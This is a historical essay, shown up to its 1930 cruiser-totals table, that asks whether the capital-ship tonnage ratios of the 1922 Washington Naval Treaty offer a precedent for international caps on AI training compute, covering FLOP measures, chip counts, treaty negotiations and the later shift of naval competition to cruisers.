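# The Washington Naval Treaty's capital-ship ratios as a precedent for capping AI compute

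## What is being compared: battleship tonnage and computing power

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922, to end a race in battleship building. The treaty limited the total weight of each country's battleships, in fixed proportions between countries, and limited the size of any single ship. It stayed in force until the end of 1936.

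Compute is the AI industry's term for computing power, the work that chips do to train or run an AI system. Governments already attach legal duties to large amounts of it, and some researchers want a treaty that would cap it. Like the naval treaty of 1922, such a treaty would limit something measurable in the hope of limiting something much harder to measure, which was fighting strength then and would be AI capability now. Whether the naval experience is relevant to the AI proposals depends first on what tonnage and compute are, and why people chose them as measures.

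### The battleship and the ton

A battleship in 1921 was a large steel warship with thick armor and very big guns. A battlecruiser carried similar guns but gave up some armor for speed. Naval officers called both capital ships. For ships built from then on, the treaty defined the term more precisely, as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a caliber above 8 inches. Most existing capital ships far exceeded these thresholds. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) lists by name the 70 capital ships that the five navies could keep. The American ones ranged from 20,000 to 32,600 tons, and Britain's *Hood* displaced 41,200.

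Naval staffs ranked fleets by their capital ships because few other ships could stand up to one in a gun battle, and a cruiser that met a battleship had to run. The country with the stronger line of battleships could therefore expect to control the sea, and its smaller ships worked under their protection. This power also brought prestige. Costlow (2022) writes in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that people of the day considered capital ships the ultimate symbols of military power.

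In November 1921, a London newspaper asked experts about the American proposals. Admiral Sir Percy Scott answered that changes in naval and aerial warfare had made building battleships "insane policy." Vice-Admiral Mark Kerr called capital-ship tonnage a sound basis for comparing the American, Japanese and British navies. A report of their answers survives in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

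The American government shared Kerr's view. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) sets out the position it presented on the conference's first day. After President Warren Harding welcomed the delegates, his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised them with a detailed plan. Hughes said his naval experts had advised him that capital-ship tonnage could fairly measure the relative strength of navies, because smaller warships ought to stay in reasonable proportion to the big ones. Capital-ship tonnage could therefore represent the whole fleet only while the rest of the fleet stayed in proportion. Hughes also proposed total limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the final treaty left those out.

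Tonnage here means displacement, the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. Weight is not the same as fighting power, but guns, armor and engines are all heavy, so a designer working within a fixed weight can add more of one only by reducing another.

A ship's weight changes with what's on board, especially fuel, and a navy that expects to cross the Pacific needs much more fuel than one that stays in the Mediterranean. The negotiators therefore used standard displacement, the weight of the ship fully manned, armed and supplied for sea, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, describes this as a useful compromise and points out that no ship was ever actually in that condition. Ships already afloat kept the tonnage that their own navies had assigned under national systems of measurement, so the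 1922 balance was based on figures that weren't all measured in quite the same way.

Battleships were easy to limit because they were few, expensive and slow to build. By Hughes's account, the United States had already spent over $330 million on fifteen unfinished ships. The treaty allowed a navy to lay down a replacement seventeen years after the old ship was completed and swap the two at twenty years, which left about three years for construction.

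Capital ships were hard to hide. The treaty had no inspection clause. Each government told the others when it laid a keel and how big the ship would be, but naval officers had a fair idea of rival fleets anyway. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* for January 1923, American officers compared a future British first line of 20 ships and 558,950 tons with their own 18 ships and 525,850 tons, and worried that Japan's *Mutsu* was a knot or so faster than the *Maryland*.

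The American plan left naval aircraft unlimited, on the ground that builders could readily adapt them from commercial types. That exception complicates the comparison with AI compute, because AI chips are commercial goods.

### The chip and the FLOP

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets those numbers. The computer takes in a piece of data, usually text split into short fragments called tokens, makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this trillions of times. Using the finished model is called inference. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, though inference for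 millions of users may use more compute in total.

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic by carrying out enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which is no longer the newest. It costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Companies connect tens of thousands of AI chips in data centers, which are industrial buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment.

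The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. Nobody counts them one by one. For a standard language model the common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

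An H100 can in theory do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision typical of training, and a reasonable guess is that it sustains 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10,000 of them would finish the training run in about 18 days. "Compute" can mean either the speed of a stock of chips, in operations per second, or the size of a training run, in total operations. A government can limit either, but a limit on one doesn't automatically limit the other, since a smaller stock can do the same run if its owner waits longer.

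Chips differ in quality, as ships did, so counting them is not enough. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the American stock of AI chips at 14.3 million and the Chinese stock at 4.6 million, about three to one, and adds that the gap in computing power is wider because the American chips are better. Treaty drafters account for such differences by converting chips to a common unit. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement, that unit is the H100-equivalent, and the rules apply to clusters starting at 16 H100-equivalents. Much like standard displacement, the H100-equivalent reduces unlike objects to one number by a convention that everyone can apply, but it leaves out some things that matter in use.

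The argument that governments can count compute is much like the argument that they could count battleships. Sastry and colleagues write that compute is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others off the chips), quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. When they wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Nvidia then had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the main type of AI chip. Data and algorithms are different because anyone with a copy can make another for free.

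Data centers are also conspicuous. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts by December 2025. A large data center takes about as long to build as a battleship did. The paper estimates that going from approval to running chips takes from 22 months (in the United Arab Emirates) to 42 months (in Germany).

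But while anyone who saw the *Hood* knew what it was for, a satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show whether the machines inside are training a new model, answering chatbot questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding out would require the owner to monitor and report, and that some sites might be underground. Training spread over many small sites would be even harder to spot, though according to Astral Codex Ten the largest successful run of that kind was only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

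Compute also raises the same doubt as tonnage did about whether the number tracks what people care about. More compute predictably improves a model's general performance, which is the main reason to monitor it. But better algorithms also get more out of the same compute. CSIS argues that countries should be compared by whether they can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory to match a rival's best training run, not by their national totals. It thinks China probably can do this.

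### Four kinds of limit

People use the word "cap" loosely in this debate. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of AI systems above a set amount of compute. This would limit each system rather than the world's total computing power, so a country could build any number of smaller systems. The word "cap" covers four different rules, which need separate names.

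A total cap, or quantitative limit, restricts how much a party may have altogether. The Washington Naval Treaty, for example, allowed the United States 525,000 tons of replacement capital ships. The closest compute example is the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation that set national quotas of computing power. According to the National Institute for Public Policy, the Commerce Department rescinded it in 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

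A qualitative limit applies to each item individually. Under the Washington treaty, no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Article IV of the draft treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above would take about six times that much compute.

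A ratio fixes the parties' totals relative to one another. The American, British and Japanese allowances of 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000 tons work out at 5:5:3. Halving all three would have left the ratio untouched, so an argument over the ratio is about rank and has little to do with how many ships exist. (The limits did interact. At 35,000 tons apiece, the totals allowed the Americans and the British fifteen full-size ships each, and the Japanese nine.)

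No agreement sets a ratio for compute. The closest proposal is Plan A, a 2026 plan for a US-China deal that would also give middle-sized powers a share of compute for joining. Negotiators who wanted a ratio would first have to agree on the present balance, which is difficult because the published figures measure different things and differ widely. The United States leads China three to one in CSIS's chip count. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States in 2025 and 14 percent in China, which is more than five to one. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a projection by the AI company Anthropic of about eleven to one if the United States tightens its export controls.

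Finally, a threshold can trigger duties without forbidding anything. European and American lawmakers have used compute this way, and so does the draft treaty in its middle band. A government would have to report any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before it started, though the new international agency could also order a pause. The naval treaty has no exact counterpart. Its closest provision required each power to notify the others of each replacement ship, but those ships already fell under the caps.

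### The question, and who has asked it

The question is whether the naval record gives evidence about how limits based on a measured quantity fare when the technology behind the measure is changing fast. The negotiators of the 1922 treaty foresaw this problem and provided for a new conference after eight years, expressly because of "possible technical and scientific developments." Eight years was less than half the working life they assumed for a battleship. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that data-center operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years. If tonnage stopped tracking naval strength even at the slower pace of battleship replacement, that should worry anyone drafting a compute limit. Evidence that tonnage remained a good measure would be weaker reassurance, since a compute measure could become outdated sooner.

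Few writers have made this comparison at length. Scholars of the Washington treaty mostly apply its lessons to nuclear weapons. Costlow does this, and *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) does so for talks with China. Writers on AI also tend to draw on nuclear precedents. Ferguson bases his case for AI arms control on the Cold War, and Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to the similarities between compute and uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) models parts of its draft on nuclear agreements, and a talk about the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, adds the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the ozone treaty as precedents. The National Institute for Public Policy rejects all these analogies, arguing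 that arms control mechanisms were not designed for things like compute, chip factories, talent and energy.

The Washington treaty appears in a note to the book's draft treaty as an example of naming the ships to be scrapped. It also comes up in online forum threads about pausing AI, where people have argued over whether America's rapid wartime building of aircraft carriers shows that a restricted technology rebounds once the limits end.

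## The 1922 treaty: how the ratio was set and what it limited

### The race before the conference

In 1916 the United States began a program of sixteen capital ships, ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By November 1921 it had finished one, the *Maryland*, and was building the other fifteen, some of which were more than 80 percent complete. According to a history published by the U.S. Navy, President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added over 50 first-line vessels, enough for the American fleet to surpass the British one. Voters turned against Wilson's agenda in the 1920 election, and the winner, Harding, saw that arms limitation was popular.

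Japan was working toward eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers. In February 1921 the British government told Parliament that Japan had just completed one battleship, was due to complete three more battleships and two battlecruisers by the end of 1923, and had ten more ships planned (Hansard, 1921).

Britain had stopped building capital ships and the war had left it nearly bankrupt, but it was preparing to build four more. Sir John Salmond, the judge who represented New Zealand at the conference, reported home that each would have approached 50,000 tons and cost about £10 million. Salmond (1922), *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, calls the treaty's purpose primarily financial, because such ships began to go out of date as soon as a rival built something better. The four ships may have been partly a bluff. Navy General Board, a naval history website, holds that Britain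 formalized the orders a few weeks before the conference purely to have something to bargain away, and that the Treasury never intended to pay for them.

### Hughes's offer

Before proposing any numbers, Hughes told the delegates that one country's building program always led to another's, so regulating the competition was useless and the only way out was to end it at once. Every country would lose money it had already spent, he said, and none could be expected to take such losses alone.

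Hughes proposed that the three largest naval powers abandon all their capital-ship building, including ships they had only planned, and scrap many older ships. Each country's share would reflect its existing strength, measured in capital-ship tonnage. He then went through the navies one at a time and named the ships each would give up.

For the United States, he offered to scrap all fifteen unfinished ships, which would have totaled 618,000 tons, and fifteen older battleships totaling 227,740 tons. The Spectator (1921) printed the combined figure a week later as 845,740 tons, "actual and potential." He asked Britain to drop its four planned ships (172,000 tons by the American estimate) and dispose of nineteen older ones, some of which it had already scrapped. He asked Japan to give up seven new ships and ten old ones, and to cancel eight more it had not begun. He postponed the question of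 France and Italy because the war had disrupted their navies.

The three totals add up to 1,878,043 tons. About 57 percent of that was in new ships, nearly all of them unfinished and some not yet started.

| Power | Hughes's request, November 1921 | Final terms, February 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 ships, 845,740 tons | 30 ships, 820,540 tons |
| British Empire | 23 ships, 583,375 tons | 20 existing ships, over 400,000 tons; the four planned ships; four more old ships (91,500 tons) once two new ones were ready |
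| Japan | 17 ships, 448,928 tons; eight ships not begun | 18 ships, over 400,000 tons; eight ships not begun |
| France, Italy | Left for later | Nothing at once |

The British and Japanese tonnages in the last column are Salmond's round figures. The American figure is Hughes's total, minus the tonnage of two new ships that the United States kept, plus that of the two old ones it scrapped in their place. Two of the thirty American ships became aircraft carriers, because the treaty let each power convert two hulls that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

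### Why five, five and three

The delegates based the shares on an approximate estimate of the navies as they stood when the conference met. Salmond thought Britain would have received more than the United States if the shares had reflected each country's need for a navy. If they had reflected what each could afford after the war, the United States would have received more than Britain, and Japan, whose economy Naval Gazing puts at only 18 percent the size of America's, would have received much less than it did.

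The result depended on how unfinished ships were counted. Hughes explained his method in a cable published as the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He wrote that he had taken existing strength, including the work already done on ships under construction, rather than picking a ratio for Japan. According to *The Naval Ratio*, a November dispatch from the Australian Press Association, a half-built ship counted as half a ship. This method suited the United States, which had fifteen ships under construction. Hughes calculated that the true ratio of the American fleet to the Japanese was closer to 10 to 5 than to 10 to 6, and he had proposed 6 to be generous.

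Leaving out the unfinished ships changes the ratio slightly. Hughes's plan would have left the United States with 500,650 tons of capital ships and Japan with 299,700, or 59.9 percent of the American total. That figure is so close to 60 percent partly because Hughes's experts chose which old ships each side would keep. Japan's naval experts wanted 70 percent.

Counting work in progress also rewards a government for starting ships, or at least ordering them, shortly before negotiations. The late British orders make sense given that incentive.

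### The totals

The delegates signed the treaty twelve weeks after Hughes's speech. Its first three articles bound the parties to keep only the ships on the treaty's lists, dispose of the others and abandon their building programs (HM Stationery Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924).

A navy could dispose of a ship by sinking it, breaking it up or converting it into a target, though it could keep only one target ship at a time. Within six months of the treaty's taking effect, the navy had to remove the guns, ammunition, range-finders, radio equipment and turret machinery, and either the engines or the side armor and conning tower. It then had a year to finish the disposal. The treaty took effect when the powers deposited their ratifications on August 17, 1923, so they had to finish disposing of the first group of ships by February 1925.

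Article IV contained the famous numbers:

| Power | Fleet after the first exchanges (tons) | Article IV total (tons) | Ratio | Carrier total (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 558,950 | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

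The ratio is each country's total tonnage divided by 105,000. France and Italy each come out at 1.67, a third of the American figure, and their totals allowed each of them five ships of the maximum size. Accounts of the treaty often give their share as 1.75, but that would have meant 183,750 tons each.

The 5:5:3 ratio described future fleets, and the navies of the 1920s only approximated it. Article IV limited "replacement tonnage," meaning the tonnage each power would have once it had replaced its old ships. Britain could therefore keep 558,950 tons without breaking its limit of 525,000, while Japan had only 57 percent of the American tonnage instead of the 60 percent that the ratio implied. The schedules attached to the treaty did not reach the agreed totals until 1942, almost six years after the treaty could first lapse.

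France disliked the idea of a ratio. When it ratified the treaty, it declared that the totals did not express the relative importance of the powers' maritime interests and could not be extended to other kinds of ships.

### Limits on single ships

Articles V and VI contained the limits of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Britain kept the *Hood*, which was already 6,200 tons over.

Carriers had their own rules in Articles VII to X. Hughes had suggested totals of 80,000, 80,000 and 48,000 tons for the United States, Britain and Japan. The treaty allowed them far more, in the same 5:5:3 ratio. France and Italy each got 2.2 on that scale, a larger share than they had in battleships. A single carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total, and could save money by using hulls due to be scrapped. Because carriers were new, the treaty classed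 all existing ones as experimental and let their owners replace them at any age.

A carrier's guns could not exceed 8 inches, and at most ten could be above 6 inches, or eight on each of the two bigger ships. Naval Gazing explains the gun rules as a way to stop navies from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier. The treaty defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry aircraft, so smaller carriers did not count toward the total.

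Articles XI and XII limited every other warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but the treaty did not limit how many a country could build. Hughes had proposed totals for cruisers and destroyers of 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, with submarine totals in the same proportion. Britain proposed abolishing submarines. When that failed, its delegates refused to limit the ships they would need to hunt submarines. Salmond reports that during the war, nine or ten German submarines at a time near the British coast had kept about 3,000 British vessels busy.

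Several articles dealt with ways around the limits. A party could not build an oversized warship for a country outside the treaty, and had to notify the other parties of any warship it was building for such a country. In wartime it could not seize such a ship for its own navy. It could not give or sell its own warships to a foreign navy. In peacetime it could not prepare merchant ships for conversion into warships, except by stiffening their decks to take guns of up to 6 inches.

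### The holiday and the replacement tables

Hughes had called for a "naval holiday" of at least ten years without new capital ships. Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, preferred to keep building at a slower pace, but he lost the argument. The treaty barred laying down new capital ships until November 12, 1931, with exceptions. Britain could start two ships immediately. France and Italy could each lay down 35,000 tons in 1927 and again in 1929, although Naval Gazing notes that neither used its right to build during the holiday.

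The treaty's tables scheduled replacements year by year after the building holiday. The United States and Britain would each lay down two ships in 1931, two in 1932, one in 1933 and so on, while Japan would start one a year. As each new ship entered service, the navy would scrap older ones. A navy that lost a ship by accident could replace it immediately.

The tables also sorted the ships of the three largest navies into "pre-Jutland" and "post-Jutland." The 1916 battle of Jutland, between the British and German fleets, had taught designers that capital ships needed better protection. The negotiators evidently didn't think tonnage alone was an adequate measure, since old battleships were worth less per ton than new ones. For the mid-1920s, the tables gave the United States three post-Jutland ships, Britain three and Japan two.

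An owner could also modernize an old ship, which would have been an easy way to gain strength without adding to the fleet. The treaty therefore banned reconstruction except for defense against aircraft and submarines. For that purpose a navy could add up to 3,000 tons per ship, either as armored decks or as "bulges," hollow compartments along the hull that absorb the explosion of a torpedo. It could not touch the side armor or change the size, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. (France and Italy had looser rules.)

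This careful wording still left room for dispute. Naval Gazing suggests the delegates didn't realize that deck armor that stops bombs also helps against shells falling steeply at long range. As gun ranges grew, navies also wanted to raise the elevation of their old guns so they could fire farther. The United States at first thought the treaty prohibited this, but eventually accepted Britain's reading that it did not.

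The treaty measured new ships by standard displacement, which excluded fuel because the Americans had objected to weighing each ship with a fixed fraction of its fuel aboard. The treaty's ton was the British long ton of 2,240 pounds. Tonnage was converted for countries that used the slightly lighter metric ton, so that they neither gained nor lost.

### What Japan got for accepting 60 percent

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief negotiator, had accepted Hughes's plan in principle but not the 60 percent figure. The minutes of his private talks with Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, show what influenced him. American officials read the minutes aloud at a meeting in 1936, and Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the record of that meeting, quotes them at length.

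On December 2, 1921, Kato said he believed that Japan was entitled to 70 percent, but he didn't want to argue about technicalities. He didn't see how he could justify conceding 60 percent to the Japanese people. He said that whenever the Americans built fortifications on their Pacific islands, the news caused alarm in Japan. It would help him if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications and bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and Japan would do the same on Formosa (now Taiwan) and other islands. Even then, he would find 60 percent difficult to accept.

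Hughes had first suggested that either country could fortify its islands if it notified the other, which could then cancel the whole naval agreement. After hearing Kato out, he said the Americans might consider a freeze on fortifications, but only if Japan also accepted the naval plan and a wider political settlement.

Under the resulting Article XIX, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases in listed parts of the Pacific, and not to enlarge their existing repair facilities or coastal defenses there. The freeze covered Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutian Islands on the American side, Hong Kong on the British, and Formosa and several island groups on the Japanese. It excluded Hawaii, which Kato had asked to include, and Singapore, which lies at about 104 degrees east, because Britain's part of the zone began at 110.

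A battle fleet that crosses an ocean needs docks, fuel and repair yards at the far end. Salmond explains the ban as a way to keep each power from shortening the effective distance between itself and the others. On this account, Japan accepted fewer battleships in return for making it harder for American ones to fight near Japan. With 60 percent of the American tonnage, Japan could therefore have well over 60 percent of the American strength in the western Pacific, where it expected to need it.

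Some Americans thought that Japan had won. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), reprinted by Teaching American History, dismisses the quarrel over 10:6 or 10:7 as a distraction from Japan's real objective and calls the outcome an unprecedented naval victory for Japan. But at the 1936 meeting, General Stanley Embick said that the Army considered the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral William Standley noted that the United States had held the islands for 38 years without fortifying them. On that view, the Americans gave up a right to fortify that they were unlikely to use. Norman Davis, who led the meeting, said instead that they had surrendered superiority in the Pacific for a promise of political stability there, and had not received that stability.

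### The *Mutsu*

The second concession let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a 33,800-ton battleship with 16-inch guns. Hughes had listed it for scrapping because he counted it as launched but unfinished. Japanese newspapers protested in November that the navy had already commissioned it. Kato told Hughes on December 2 that it had been commissioned two days earlier and had steamed 500 miles under its own power. Schoolchildren's donations had helped pay for it. According to *The Naval Ratio*, a Press Association dispatch of December 14, Japan then accepted the ratio without conditions, but Kato pleaded for the *Mutsu*, and the Americans gave in after a long meeting on December 13.

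Hughes had left the United States, Britain and Japan one post-Jutland ship each: the *Maryland*, the *Hood* and the *Nagato*. The *Mutsu* gave Japan a second, which upset the balance. The British government told Parliament that the United States then insisted on completing two more modern ships, and that Britain saw no alternative but to build two as well if the proportions were to hold (Hansard, 1922).

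Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped the older *Settsu*. The United States finished the *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, 32,600 tons each, and gave up the *Delaware* and *North Dakota*. Britain was allowed to build two 35,000-ton ships in exchange for scrapping four old ones. American officers were soon unhappy about the two new British ships. The U.S. Naval Institute calculated in 1923 that each would fire a broadside of 20,000 pounds, compared with 16,800 for the *Colorado* or *West Virginia*.

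To spare one ship of 33,800 tons, the conference had approved 169,000 tons of modern battleships that were not in Hughes's plan. It also raised the long-term totals by 5 percent, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. The parties kept the ratio unchanged by raising the tonnages instead.

### The Four-Power Treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan and France signed the Four-Power Treaty, the wider settlement that Hughes wanted, on December 13, 1921. They promised to respect one another's rights in their Pacific islands, to hold a joint conference if a dispute among them seemed likely to escalate, and to consult if an outside power threatened those rights, but they did not promise to fight.

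The Four-Power Treaty mattered to the naval ratio because its last article ended the alliance between Britain and Japan, most recently renewed in 1911. Had the alliance continued, the two allied fleets would have had a combined limit of 840,000 tons to America's 525,000, and parity with Britain would have looked much less attractive in Washington. Japan lost an ally but gained a treaty with all its main naval rivals. Kato told Hughes that such an agreement would greatly help him defend the 60 percent figure at home.

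### What the Americans had read

Unknown to Kato, a secret American office called the Black Chamber, run by the codebreaker Herbert Yardley, was reading the Japanese government's instructions to its delegation. These showed Hughes the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept. According to a history published by the U.S. Army, this put the United States in a powerful negotiating position. Yardley received the Distinguished Service Medal, and his office had better funding until Secretary of State Henry Stimson closed it in 1929.

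The effect of the codebreaking is harder to judge. The 60 percent figure follows from the tonnages Hughes proposed on the opening day, not from the intercepts. But from them he could learn that refusing to go higher would not wreck the conference. A negotiator without that knowledge might have settled at 65 percent. Even with it, Hughes still conceded the base freeze and the *Mutsu* to get 60 percent.

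### Changing the treaty and leaving it

The negotiators expected circumstances and technology to change, and Article XXI provided for both. A power that believed new circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call a conference at any time. Separately, the United States had to arrange the eight-year review of technical developments, which fell due after August 1931.

In either case the parties could only meet and talk. Amendments needed every party's agreement, so any one government could block them. The treaty also had no escalator clause. If a country outside it built a 45,000-ton battleship, the five powers could confer, but none could match the ship on its own authority.

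Salmond regretted that the conference had found no way to limit aircraft. He pointed out that the treaty restricted further development of the battleship but not of aircraft, the battleship's most formidable future threat, and that this made the future efficiency of the limited fleets uncertain.

A party at war could suspend most of its obligations for the duration if it thought the war affected its naval security. If the other parties could not then agree on temporary changes to the treaty, each of them could also suspend most of its obligations until the war ended. Even then, no party could bring back a ship condemned to scrapping or seize one under construction for a foreign navy.

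The treaty ran until at least December 31, 1936. A party could end it on that date by giving notice by the end of 1934. Otherwise, it would continue until two years after a party gave notice. One country's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they had to meet within a year of the notice. The long notice period gave the others time to prepare. Since a battleship took about three years to build, a power that kept to the rules could not have an oversized one in service until roughly five years after giving notice.

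## Cruisers, carriers and overweight ships: where competition went after 1922

Long before any government gave notice of withdrawal from the 1922 treaty, the navies found ways to gain strength that it did not stop. They did this mostly by legal means, building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and designing some ships to fall just outside one of its definitions. But Italy and Japan also built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed and misstated their tonnage.

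### The 10,000-ton cruiser

Cruisers were fast, lightly armored ships that scouted for the battle fleet and protected or hunted merchant shipping. According to Naval Gazing, the delegates at Washington based the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on an existing British class, the *Hawkins*. Most other cruisers of the time were smaller, such as the American *Omaha* class, which carried 6-inch guns.

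Nobody had to build up to the 10,000-ton limit, but a 7,000-ton cruiser would be in trouble against a 10,000-ton one. A 1925 newspaper article in Papers Past reported that experts in all the leading navies were putting as much speed and striking power as possible into ships of this size. It forecast a new arms race in cruisers instead of battleships. Britain was then building five ships of the *Kent* type at about £3 million each. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credits the Washington conference with creating the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns.

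British ministers gave Parliament several counts of the world's cruisers, which appear in Hansard (1925), Hansard (1927), Hansard (1930) and Hansard (1937).

| Power | Laid down, November 1918 to April 1925 | Under construction, February 1927 | Laid down since 1918 with guns up to 6.1 inches, as of July 1930 | With 8-inch guns, built or building, February 1937 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 5 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
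| United States | 10 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Japan | 19 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| France | 5 | not given | 4 | 7 |
| Italy | 2 | not given | 4 | 7 |

The 1925 figures start at the end of the war, so they include ships begun before the treaty. Britain's cruiser building is better evidence of the treaty's effect. In the twelve years after the war, Britain laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less, even though it wanted many cruisers and was short of money, which should have led it to build small ones.

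After the treaty, naval competition moved to cruisers but became much cheaper. By 1937 the five Washington powers had built or were building 59 cruisers with 8-inch guns, all begun after they signed. The heavy cruisers that the United States, Britain and Japan were eventually allowed came to 435,200 tons, less than half of the roughly one million tons of new capital ships they had given up. A *Kent*-class cruiser also cost less than a third as much as one of the battlecruisers that Britain canceled. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, overstates this shift in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) when he concludes that the naval holiday was "a fiction" and that the treaty only redirected competition into heavy cruisers and submarines.

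High speed and 8-inch guns left little weight for armor, so treaty cruisers could do a lot of damage to one another but not absorb much. The American *Pensacola* carried ten 8-inch guns at 32.5 knots, with side armor 2.5 to 4 inches thick. Its designers were so careful about weight that it came out at 9,100 tons, 900 below the limit. In January 1931 the *Daily Express* asked whether the British-built *Canberra* and *Australia* were "death traps." Another London paper, quoted in Papers Past's *Royal Navy Cruisers*, was glad that the Admiralty had finally broken with the treaty's "artificial standard."

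Cruiser numbers also undermined Hughes's assumption that smaller warships would stay in proportion to capital ships. The 1925 article in Papers Past counted 40 modern British cruisers, 19 Japanese and 9 American. In battleships, the United States was supposed to equal Britain and be well ahead of Japan.

### Why the Geneva conference failed

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva in 1927 to limit the ships that the Washington treaty had left out. France and Italy declined. The American delegates wanted to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, with up to 300,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 180,000 for Japan. They also wanted to keep allowing 10,000-ton cruisers, because their navy planned to build 25 of them.

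Britain said it needed 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes. It could not afford that many large ones, so it proposed capping the number of 10,000-ton cruisers and limiting the rest to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. Even so, the British plan came to about 560,000 tons. To fit 70 cruisers into 300,000 tons, Britain would have had to keep them under 4,300 tons on average.

Britain and the United States both accepted equality in principle but disagreed about what should be equal. British admirals wanted ships in many places at once, so they cared about how many they had. The Americans expected to fight in the Pacific, far from their bases, and preferred bigger ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), written during the talks, records that the United States refused to give up 10,000-ton cruisers or accept less cruiser tonnage than Britain. Britain denied wanting a stronger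 navy overall.

The British also suggested smaller battleships, of 28,500 tons with 13.5-inch guns. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) calls this self-serving, since only Britain used guns of that caliber. Japan wanted a better ratio than it had received for battleships, but the talks broke down before that became the deciding issue.

The conference ended in August without an agreement. Many people blamed the naval experts, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) repeats a joke that the conference had been like "inviting bookmakers and jockeys to abolish horse racing."

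### The totals of 1930

The same three powers reached a deal in London in April 1930. The Depression had made them keener to save money, and no one wanted another Geneva. The Naval Submarine League adds that Britain and the United States had by then accepted that they needed different kinds of ships. The treaty therefore divided cruisers into two groups according to whether they carried guns above 6.1 inches. It gave the Americans more of the heavy ones and the British more of the light ones. The text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, sets these totals for the end of 1936:

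| Category | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

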